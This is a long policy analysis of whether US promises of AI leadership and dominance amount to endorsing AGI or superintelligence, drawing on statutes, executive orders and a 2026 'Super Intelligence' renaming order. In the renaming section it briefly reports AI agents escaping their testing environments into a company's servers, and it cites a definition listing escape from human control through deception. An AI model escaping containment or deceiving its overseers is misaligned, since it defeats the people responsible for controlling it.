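# Does official backing for AI leadership extend to building AGI or superintelligence?

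## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is official policy in the United States. At the start of 2021, Congress wrote the aim of "continued United States leadership" in AI research into law, now in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Donald Trump signed three days into his second term, put the aim more strongly, making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity repeated the phrase (Federal Register, 2026). Other governments have set similar goals. China's State Council, for instance, announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

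The leading AI companies describe their aim in different words. The mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is to see that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gave the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also published an essay after its first ten years whose author thinks the company is "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had put Meta's AI teams into a new superintelligence division.

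Elected officials have promised to lead in AI, and the companies that would lead are trying to build machines that match or surpass people. Does the promise amount to approval of what those companies are trying to build? Someone who wants her country to have the best AI industry in the world may also want superintelligence, may oppose it, or may never have thought about it. To find out which of these describes the American government, and whether its view counts as the public's, we first need to know what the terms mean and what kind of document each promise appears in.

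### AGI and superintelligence

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. This definition is workable, but it is one of many. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) found no agreed definition and set the companies' versions side by side. OpenAI's founding charter of 2018 defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

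These definitions sound alike, but the same machine could meet one and not the other. Google DeepMind could apply the term AGI to a system that does nearly every kind of mental task as well as an ordinary office worker and none of them better, but OpenAI could not, since its charter requires a system that outperforms people. The definitions also cover different abilities. Much economically valuable work consists of lifting, driving and nursing, and a system without a body might do badly at all of it while passing any test of cognition. Fletcher and Vu Khan also point out that none of the companies has settled whether to compare a system with the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random.

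AGI has also been defined by profit. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Vu Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from some of the benefits of the work. Some people think AGI has already been reached. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that current models are a kind of AGI because her company's model Claude can write code about as well as its top engineers. If she is right, companies have in one sense already built AGI, and an official who backs "building AGI" in that sense is committed to a good deal less than one who has the stricter sense in mind.

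Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (Tewari, 2026) traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good suggested that the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularized the term and discussed at length how hard such systems might be to control.

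The companies do not all use "superintelligence" in its strict sense either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that superintelligence could be less than a decade away, but he meant systems that exceed human performance "across a broad range of critical tasks", as reported in Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. A system could meet that definition and still perform worse than people at many tasks outside the range, in which case it would not be the machine Good described.

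A third usage is distinct from both. Since September 29, 2026, federal agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence", two words with capitals, for everything the law already defined as artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The label involves no test of ability, so it covers even a spam filter.

### Which official texts bind anyone

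Promises of AI leadership appear in four kinds of American document, which differ greatly in who had to agree to them and who has to obey them.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed again over his veto. It binds whomever it addresses until Congress changes it or it expires. The 2021 statute on AI requires the president to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative for ten years. One of the initiative's four purposes is leadership in AI research and development. The statute's main duties fall on the president and federal agencies. Congress included "progress toward artificial general intelligence" among thirteen subjects on which an advisory committee should make recommendations.

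An executive order is a written directive that the president issues alone. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but that power has been accepted since George Washington's day. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide by an attorney at Congress's research service, an order counts as law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated to him. Otherwise, the order has no legal effect, and a court can stop officials from enforcing it.

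Even a valid order mostly directs officials. It affects private people indirectly, for example by changing the terms on which agencies hire contractors. Trump's January 2025 order on AI is typical. It instructs his advisers and agency heads, and under its last clause it creates no rights that private parties could enforce against the government in court.

Orders are also easy to undo. Joe Biden issued an order on the safe development of AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund one. It can also write an order's terms into a statute, which a later president cannot revoke alone. Congress can ratify an order after the fact, normally by passing a law, though Richards notes that in rare circumstances inaction has been enough. But Congress usually leaves orders alone, and one study he cites suggests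 that it has modified fewer than 4 percent of them.

A presidential memorandum works much like an executive order, and Justice Department lawyers have advised that the difference in title does not affect its legal force. But an executive order of general application must be published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while a memorandum is published there only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. Many national security memoranda are classified and may remain so for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

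An action plan has the least force of the four. Trump's January 2025 order gave his advisers 180 days to write one for AI, and the White House published it that July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, states that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Most of the rest is explanation followed by lists of "Recommended Policy Actions", which bind nobody. For instance, the plan recommends that the federal standards institute revise its guidance on AI risk, but the guidance stays the same until the institute does so.

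Orders, memoranda and action plans are executive documents, meaning that a president or his staff can issue them without a vote of the legislature. The United States also has a statute on AI leadership, but the terms "dominance" and "the most powerful AI systems" come from executive documents.

### Four attitudes a government can take

A text of any form can express different attitudes to a project. Officials may adopt the project as a goal, pay for it, permit it, or never have considered it. The history of supersonic passenger flight has examples of all four.

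In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for fostering civil aviation. No pilot broke the sound barrier in level flight until 1947. The lawmakers of 1926 backed aviation but had no position on whether airliners should fly faster than sound.

John F. Kennedy adopted a supersonic airliner as a goal in June 1963, when he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that the government would join with industry to develop one. Congress then paid for the project for several years, with Boeing as the main contractor. In 1971 Congress cut off the money, although Richard Nixon still wanted the airplane. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, permitted Concorde to make limited flights to New York and Washington on a trial basis. Britain and France had built Concorde, and the American government had neither made it a goal nor paid for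 it.

Endorsement in the full sense means approving something as a goal, and only Kennedy's attitude, and Nixon's after him, meets that definition. Payment often accompanies endorsement, but a legislator can vote for the money because the factory is in her district. Permission leaves others free to act, and someone can give it while being indifferent to the project or even disliking it. From the outside, permission can look the same as never having considered the matter, since in both cases the builder goes ahead and nobody stops him. The difference is that with permission, someone in authority has looked at the project and decided to allow it.

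These four attitudes do not cover every case. When Congress asked for advice on progress toward AGI, it showed that it was aware of the idea, but it did no more than ask. Still, most disputes about what a government has approved arise because someone treats one of these attitudes as another.

### The argument from leadership

We can call the inference from official promises to public approval the argument from leadership.

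1. Officials endorsed AI leadership.
2. AI leadership includes or requires AGI or superintelligence.
3. Endorsing a goal endorses what it includes or requires.
4. Officials' endorsement counts as the voters' endorsement.

Therefore, building AGI or superintelligence has democratic approval.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true and their terms keep the same meaning throughout. The argument can also seem natural. If America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, and the most powerful systems anyone is trying to build are superintelligent, then the president's own advisers seem to have already asked for superintelligence.

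"Includes" and "requires" are different claims. If leadership *includes* superintelligence, having it is part of what leading means. If leadership *requires* superintelligence, a country without it would fall behind, so it is a means to something else. The premise about endorsing a goal might hold for parts of the goal but not for means to it. "AGI or superintelligence" also combines two aims that a defender may want to separate, because an argument that succeeds for systems about as capable as people could still fail for systems far beyond them. The premise about voters has to establish something different when the official text is a statute that hundreds of elected legislators passed than when it is a plan by three presidential advisers.

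The answer matters a good deal to the companies, partly because of what they have said themselves. OpenAI holds that AGI "must be democratically governed" if it is to benefit everyone, and Altman wrote that key decisions about AI need to come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. If the argument from leadership works, a company accused of choosing humanity's future on its own can reply that elected governments had already chosen it. Otherwise, it has to find a democratic mandate elsewhere or admit that it is going ahead without one.

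Existing public approval of superintelligence would make its opponents' case harder. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella reported. If the public has already approved superintelligence through its representatives, Sanders is asking Congress to reverse a democratic decision, and he owes the public a reason to change its mind. Otherwise, he is asking Congress to make the decision for the first time.

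Neither result would show whether building such systems is wise, because the merit of an idea doesn't depend on whether voters have been asked about it or have approved it.

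## What American executive documents say the country is pursuing

The first premise of the argument from leadership, that officials endorsed AI leadership, is true. Between February 2019 and June 2026, the Trump and Biden administrations put the goal into nine major executive documents. But the premise supports the case for AGI only if at least one of those documents uses "leadership" to mean something close to AGI, either by naming AGI or by describing it in other words.

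### From leadership to dominance

Trump was already using his current wording in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT came out, when he signed the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic leadership "in AI R&D and deployment". Its five principles cover technological breakthroughs, technical standards, worker training, public trust and foreign markets for American AI. It defines AI, unusually, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which includes everything from basic research to data sets, rather than as a kind of machine.

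Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". He said it also meant pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad. He told agencies to follow eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and others were about protecting workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy.

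A year later Biden applied this to defense and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to harness "powerful AI" for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to cultivate a stable framework for governing AI internationally. The memorandum doesn't define "powerful AI", and nothing in the text suggests that Biden meant anything as specific as Anthropic does when it uses the phrase for systems that rival the best human experts.

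Trump's January 2025 order, number 14179, uses the same verbs as the 2019 order but a stronger noun, "dominance". The same policy sentence gives the purpose as "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" (Federal Register, 2025). The 2019 order had already listed economic competitiveness and national security, along with scientific discovery, as reasons to seek breakthroughs.

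Trump's order seeks AI dominance "in order to" promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security. None of these goals is a level of AI capability. AGI might advance all three, or it might advance one at the expense of another, for example if American companies sold more abroad because of a system that put millions of Americans out of work. Whether AGI would promote human flourishing is one of the main disagreements between its supporters and opponents, and the order takes no position on it. The order also treats dominance as a means to these goals, so AGI pursued for the sake of dominance would serve them only indirectly. If AGI turned out to endanger national security, the order's own reasons would count against building it.

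Trump's use of "sustain" also implies that the country was already dominant. No leading American company claimed to have AGI in January 2025, so dominance in his sense can't have required AGI at that point. "Enhance" implies greater dominance, but the order doesn't set a target for how much greater. The only requirement in the order for the systems themselves is that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which a chatbot with quite modest capabilities could meet.

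### What counts as winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which followed in July, gives more detail about what dominance would look like. It begins by describing a race, and its three signatories write that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". They wanted American chips, models and applications to become the "gold standard" for AI worldwide, with allies building on American technology. A country could win this race by selling good products, but it could lose to a rival with slightly worse models and many more customers.

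The sentence that calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" also calls for America to lead in applying them. The official summary page, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, explains that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", along with jobs and scientific advances. According to the plan itself, the bottleneck is "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organizations, and not necessarily a shortage of models.

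The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to speed up scientific discovery rather than to acquire AGI. In the text, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A year earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, had made the same comparison when it recommended a program to acquire AGI. Trump's order directs the Energy Department to train "scientific foundation models" on federal research data and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. It also asks for a list of at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. The department has to report each year on results such as scientific advances, publications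 and prototypes.

The Genesis Mission may well help build more general systems, since automating research is close to what OpenAI says it is doing with its automated researcher. The mission's priority fields also include semiconductors, and better chips make better AI. But a program can contribute to AGI without aiming for it, and the Energy Department could meet every challenge on its list with specialized tools.

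In December 2025 Trump tied dominance to the question of who may regulate AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the policy sentence of order 14179 but replaces the three purposes at its end. The country is now to keep its dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. American AI companies, he wrote, "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order leaves companies free to pursue AGI but doesn't favor that over other work, such as improving customer service software.

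Two White House documents from June 2026 concern security. The stated aims of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* are to harden computer systems, protect American inventions from theft and cultivate the country's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the administration has "one goal", which is to put "the best and safest tech" to use quickly against threats.

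Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Its goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". To secure it, agencies must make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff without delay, and close the gap between what staff can use and what the public can. The government's ambition therefore depends on what companies build. Intelligence analysts should have the best commercial model, whether that is a good programming assistant or, presumably, AGI.

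In the memorandum, Trump also required the AI systems that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. AGI might not meet this condition, and a superintelligence that nobody could correct would fail it, however large an advantage it offered. The condition doesn't restrict what companies may build.

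### How often the documents name AGI

The table gives the number of times that "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" appear in the public text of each document, taken together.

| Document | Date | Stated goal | Mentions | Nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House order on AI leadership | February 11, 2019 | Sustain and enhance leadership in AI research and deployment | 0 | "technological breakthroughs in AI" |
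| White House order on safe AI | October 30, 2023 | Advance and govern AI under eight principles | No full count; 0 in the purpose, principles and definitions | "dual-use foundation model" |
| White House national security memorandum | October 24, 2024 | Lead in safe AI, harness it for national security, develop international governance | 0; classified annex not counted | "frontier AI model" |
| Order 14179, in the Federal Register | January 23, 2025 | Sustain and enhance global AI dominance | 0 | None |
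| White House AI Action Plan | July 23, 2025 | Win the race for global dominance in AI | 0 | "the most powerful AI systems in the world" |
| Genesis Mission order, from Ballotpedia | November 24, 2025 | Speed up scientific discovery with AI | 0 | "scientific foundation models" |
| White House order on state AI laws | December 11, 2025 | Keep global AI dominance through light national rules | 0 | None |
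| White House order on AI and security | June 2, 2026 | Promote AI innovation and security | 0 | "covered frontier model" |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | June 5, 2026 | Secure a lasting AI advantage over adversaries | 0; classified annex not counted | "most advanced frontier models" |

Eight of the nine texts use none of the three terms. From 2021 on, the drafters could have taken at least one of the terms from a statute, and Trump's "Super Intelligence" label of September 2026 suggests that he did not dislike such language.

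The classified annexes could be an exception. Biden's memorandum had one, and Trump's called for another within 90 days. If either annex names AGI as a goal, some officials have endorsed it in the full sense. But that would do little to support the argument from leadership, since it is hard to see how voters could have approved a goal their government kept secret.

A document can also describe AGI without naming it, so counting mentions of the term isn't enough to show whether a document calls for it. But most of the phrases in the last column are comparative. The White House's 2024 memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The best general-purpose model in any year would meet that definition, and a model that met it in 2024 would not meet it today. "Most powerful" and "most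 advanced" are also comparative. AGI is supposed to be a fixed level of capability, though people disagree about what that level is. America could therefore have the most powerful AI systems in the world without having AGI, provided that nobody else had it either.

### Abilities as dangers

Some of the documents do specify what a system can do. In most of these passages, the drafters were describing a danger.

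Biden's 2023 executive order has the longest such description. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model with broad uses that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Such a model might be quite close to AGI, but Biden defined the term so that agencies could write safety guidelines and tests for these models.

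His 2024 memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were meant to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of weapons, or automate the development of other models with such dangerous abilities. Automating the development of models is a small part of the process that I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In the same memorandum, officials predicted that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", but they presented this as something the government should be ready for, not as a goal.

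Trump's June 2026 order continues this pattern with a narrower threshold. The White House asked for a classified process to measure models' skill at cyber operations, and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The threshold depends on cyber skill rather than generality, so a model that is extremely good at finding software flaws could cross it even if it is mediocre at everything else.

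The order's safety provisions for models above a certain threshold neither ask companies to build such models nor forbid them to. The order explicitly says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. A company is therefore permitted to cross the threshold on its way to AGI, with government oversight only if it volunteers for it.

The Action Plan clearly asks for more capable AI for its own sake in only one place, a short passage on the science of AI. It warns that future breakthroughs could transform the field as large language models did, and calls it imperative that the United States remain "the leading pioneer of such breakthroughs". It recommends that agencies prioritize research on "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". This passage is the strongest evidence that official backing for AI leadership extends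 to AGI, since some of the research it favors could lead there. But it sets no end point, and an official could support every project it covers while hoping that the work stops well short of machines that outperform people. The plan's next passage is about how poorly anyone understands the inner workings of today's best systems.

### What the companies told the drafters

The administration wrote the Action Plan knowing that the leading companies expected AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI had told it so in March 2025, in response to its February request for public comments.

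In its submission, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" to arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It said such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use the same digital tools as a person working at a computer, and pursue complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. By most definitions this would be AGI, and in some fields it would be more than that. OpenAI referred to AGI explicitly, opening its letter by telling officials that America's AI sector was approaching it while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

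Both companies used the forecast to argue for specific policies. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories, much more electricity for data centers, faster adoption of AI in government and closer tracking of AI's effects on the economy. The White House included some version of each in the Action Plan. For example, it recommended that agencies evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips, and study how AI affects jobs and wages.

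OpenAI had more mixed results. It wanted the government to promote American AI abroad, and the plan includes a program to export American AI products, from hardware to applications. It also wanted federal protection from a patchwork of state laws, but the plan only recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding. OpenAI had also asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, but the plan doesn't mention copyright.

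The companies can't be credited with all of this, because many other people asked for more electricity and tighter export controls, and the administration had its own reasons to want both. But the administration received a forecast together with a set of policies, and published many of the policies without the forecast. The plan says that America needs more power stations for AI, but doesn't mention that one leading American AI company expected machines at the level of Nobel Prize winners within two years.

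Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House's science office, as the main staff drafter. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post introducing the plan in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote about "advanced AI" and did not use the term AGI. He described the plan as a list of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. He also thanked the many officials whose comments improved the text and the thousands of people who sent in ideas. With so many contributors, it is risky to explain the plan's wording by any one person's beliefs.

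### Why the drafters left AGI out

None of the documents gives a reason for the omission. The drafters may not have believed in AGI, or may not have been thinking about it. That is probably true of the 2019 order, which Trump signed when few people in government had reason to think about the subject.

The reading that officials did not have AGI in mind is less convincing for the Action Plan, although some of the text supports it. The White House promised that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". That promise would be surprising from anyone who expects AGI in OpenAI's sense, which could replace a great many workers. The worry about slow adoption also fits a view of AI as a very useful product and not much more.

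Other parts of the plan, however, seem to anticipate much more powerful AI. The plan calls for intelligence on foreign frontier projects and warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks involving biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends secure data centers partly because of "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". Despite its assurances to workers, it also recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". These passages suggest an expectation that AI will keep improving, though not necessarily that it will reach AGI.

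Political caution could also explain the silence on AGI, though it could explain almost any silence. Trump has told workers that AI will complement them, which gives him a motive to avoid a term that suggests the opposite. The wording of AI orders is also a sensitive matter inside the administration. Trump turned down a draft of the June 2026 order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the order he eventually signed a scaled-back version, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical. Either way, a late objection delayed the order by almost two weeks. There's no evidence that an adviser struck "AGI" from a draft, though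 the delay makes it easy to imagine.

The explanation that best fits the later documents is that the drafters thought they could pursue their goal without naming AGI. In his announcement, Hyperdimensional's Ball asked what the government should do now so that America "succeeds with advanced AI in the future", and what foundation it could lay "with the tools we have in front of us now". Chips, electricity and people who can test models are useful whether AGI arrives in two years, in thirty or never. The term is also impractical. An order has to tell officials what to do, and it is easier to tell the National Security Agency to measure how well a model hacks than to tell an official to prepare for AGI, which the companies themselves have not agreed how to define.

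On this reading, the Action Plan prepares for very advanced AI without mentioning it, and Ball's description supports that. A critic can accept the reading and still think the omission is serious. If AGI may be close, the government faces decisions that power stations and export controls do not settle: whether anyone should build it, who would control it, and how people would live if it did most of their work. Officials who never name AGI can put off these decisions while helping to build the infrastructure that makes them urgent. The reply is that a government would want research on controlling AI, tests of dangerous abilities and better data on jobs before it made such decisions. That seems fair, but preparing for AGI is not evidence that the government wants it.

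None of these explanations helps the argument from leadership much. Officials who did not believe in AGI can't have meant to endorse it. If they did believe in it and kept quiet to avoid a political fight, they also avoided asking the public, which makes public approval harder to claim. The explanation that the goal needs no name helps the argument most, because a promise to stay ahead has no upper limit and might extend to AGI if a rival came close to building it. Whether it does depends on what staying ahead would take, which none of the nine documents specifies in its public text.

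## The 2026 order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". By the middle of October, a White House website was announcing that America was in a race for Super Intelligence and intended to win. None of his earlier major AI orders mentions superintelligence, meaning a machine smarter than people. The website does not name such a machine as the national goal either, because "Super Intelligence" is the order's new name for AI.

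### From a speech to an order

Trump announced the name on September 22 in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He told the delegates that American documents would use it from then on, and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes him describing a race: "Whoever wins AI…and now I say, whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins."

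The speech came in a bad month for the AI industry's reputation. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI was answering questions about a security incident in which AI agents under evaluation got past their barriers and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a Politico report that described the renaming as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump said he changed the name because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

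He then let his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that 65 percent of the more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation. This was the closest thing to a public vote in the episode, but it is very weak evidence of what the public wants. The only voters were followers of Trump who chose to take part. They had no option to keep the old name, and the vote was not about what companies should build. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligent machines could have voted for "super intelligence" because it sounded better.

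A week after the speech, Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, and he signed the order a few hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). He also signed a separate safety accord that day with some of the guests, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but declined to sign. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's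 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

The lunch and the accord are the day's most direct evidence of what the government has approved. The president heard from the builders about the dangers, accepted a voluntary promise from several of them, and let them continue. That permission is more than the lawmakers of 1926 gave supersonic flight, but much less than the support Kennedy gave an American airliner.

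On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure, although its name suggests a program to build something. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, will take part. Stan reports that the force has no budget and no authority from Congress. Ferguson was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would presumably fund the project, and would probably not choose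 as one of its leaders someone who was investigating two of the companies most likely to build it.

In October, Trump called "Super Intelligence" a "highly accepted new and more accurate term" and declared that people who refused to use it were "THE ENEMY!", according to Jason Blazakis's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) in Talking Points Memo. In a post on November 28, Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal went out of their way to use the old term, and wrote, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" Fox News hosts resisted anyway, according to *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026).

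### What the order changed

Under the order, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order does not change statutes, which only Congress can rewrite. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains that agencies also don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. Stanciuc adds existing grants to the list. An official who drafts new guidance on AI in hiring therefore has to call it guidance on SI, but any quotation from the 2021 statute will still read "artificial intelligence".

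The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" is the clause that matters most for the argument from leadership. In the passage that Giella quotes, the term means the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress wrote that section broadly, to cover any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, provided that people have set its objectives. Under the rest of the definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options.

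As of September 29, federal agencies must call a navigation app "Super Intelligence", because it meets the order's definition. The driver sets an objective, such as getting home quickly, and the app takes in the positions of other cars, models the traffic and recommends a route.

A machine that could outthink every human expert would normally meet the definition too, so the federal term covers superintelligence along with far less capable systems. But the statute requires "human-defined objectives", and some of the people most worried about superintelligence fear a machine that pursues objectives no human gave it. Such a machine might not count as artificial intelligence under the statute, in which case it would not be "Super Intelligence" either.

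Order 14179, the January 2025 order on AI dominance, uses the same definition. Its third section gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), according to a copy on the trade-law site CustomsMobile. Changing "global AI dominance" to "global SI dominance" would therefore leave the scope of the old policy unchanged, since both phrases refer to dominance in the same set of machines.

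Trump left room for the meaning to change. He gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language. Kratsios was to address a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any appropriate further executive action. The 60 days ended on November 28. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately.

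On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates the stock and bond markets, and Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that it has little or no power over broadcasters, who had prompted the post. It was not clear how the SEC would require anyone to use the term.

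Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found several using both terms. The State Department introduced an economic security initiative as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations. Even the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming appears under a site menu that lists "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities.

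Energy Department officials evidently count a tool for studying how materials separate as "Super Intelligence", and nobody there seems to have thought the new term required a more powerful machine.

### What happened to the 2025 orders

The clearest case of relabeling is si.gov, the White House site whose front page is titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In July 2025 the Action Plan said, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". By mid-October 2026 the corresponding sentence on si.gov began, "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards".

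The sentence makes sense under the federal definition of "SI", and it repeats the 2025 claim. Changing "has" to "builds" makes it a little more active, but America is still supposed to build an ecosystem. If "SI" means superintelligence in the strict sense, the sentence is hard to understand. An ecosystem, in the Action Plan, is a collection of chips, models, applications and the people who use them, and one country's can be larger than another's. Nobody has announced a superintelligence with a wide base of users, so the size of every country's superintelligence ecosystem would currently be zero. People who expect superintelligence also tend to worry much more about who builds it first or whether anyone can control it than about who has the most customers.

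The large heading at the top of si.gov is harder to explain as a simple swap of terms. The Action Plan described a race for global dominance in AI, so a simple swap would have produced a race for global dominance in "Super Intelligence". Instead, the heading has America in a race "for *Super Intelligence*", which makes the technology itself the goal. You can't easily race for something you already have, so a reader who knows the technical term will naturally think of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

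The text below the heading, however, uses "SI" for technology that already exists. The first line describes the site as the home of America's work "to lead the world in Super Intelligence", which is the old wording about AI with the noun changed. Further down, Trump is quoted as saying that the United States already "is the Leader in SI". A competition for schoolchildren invites them to become "SI ready" with "powerful tools available today".

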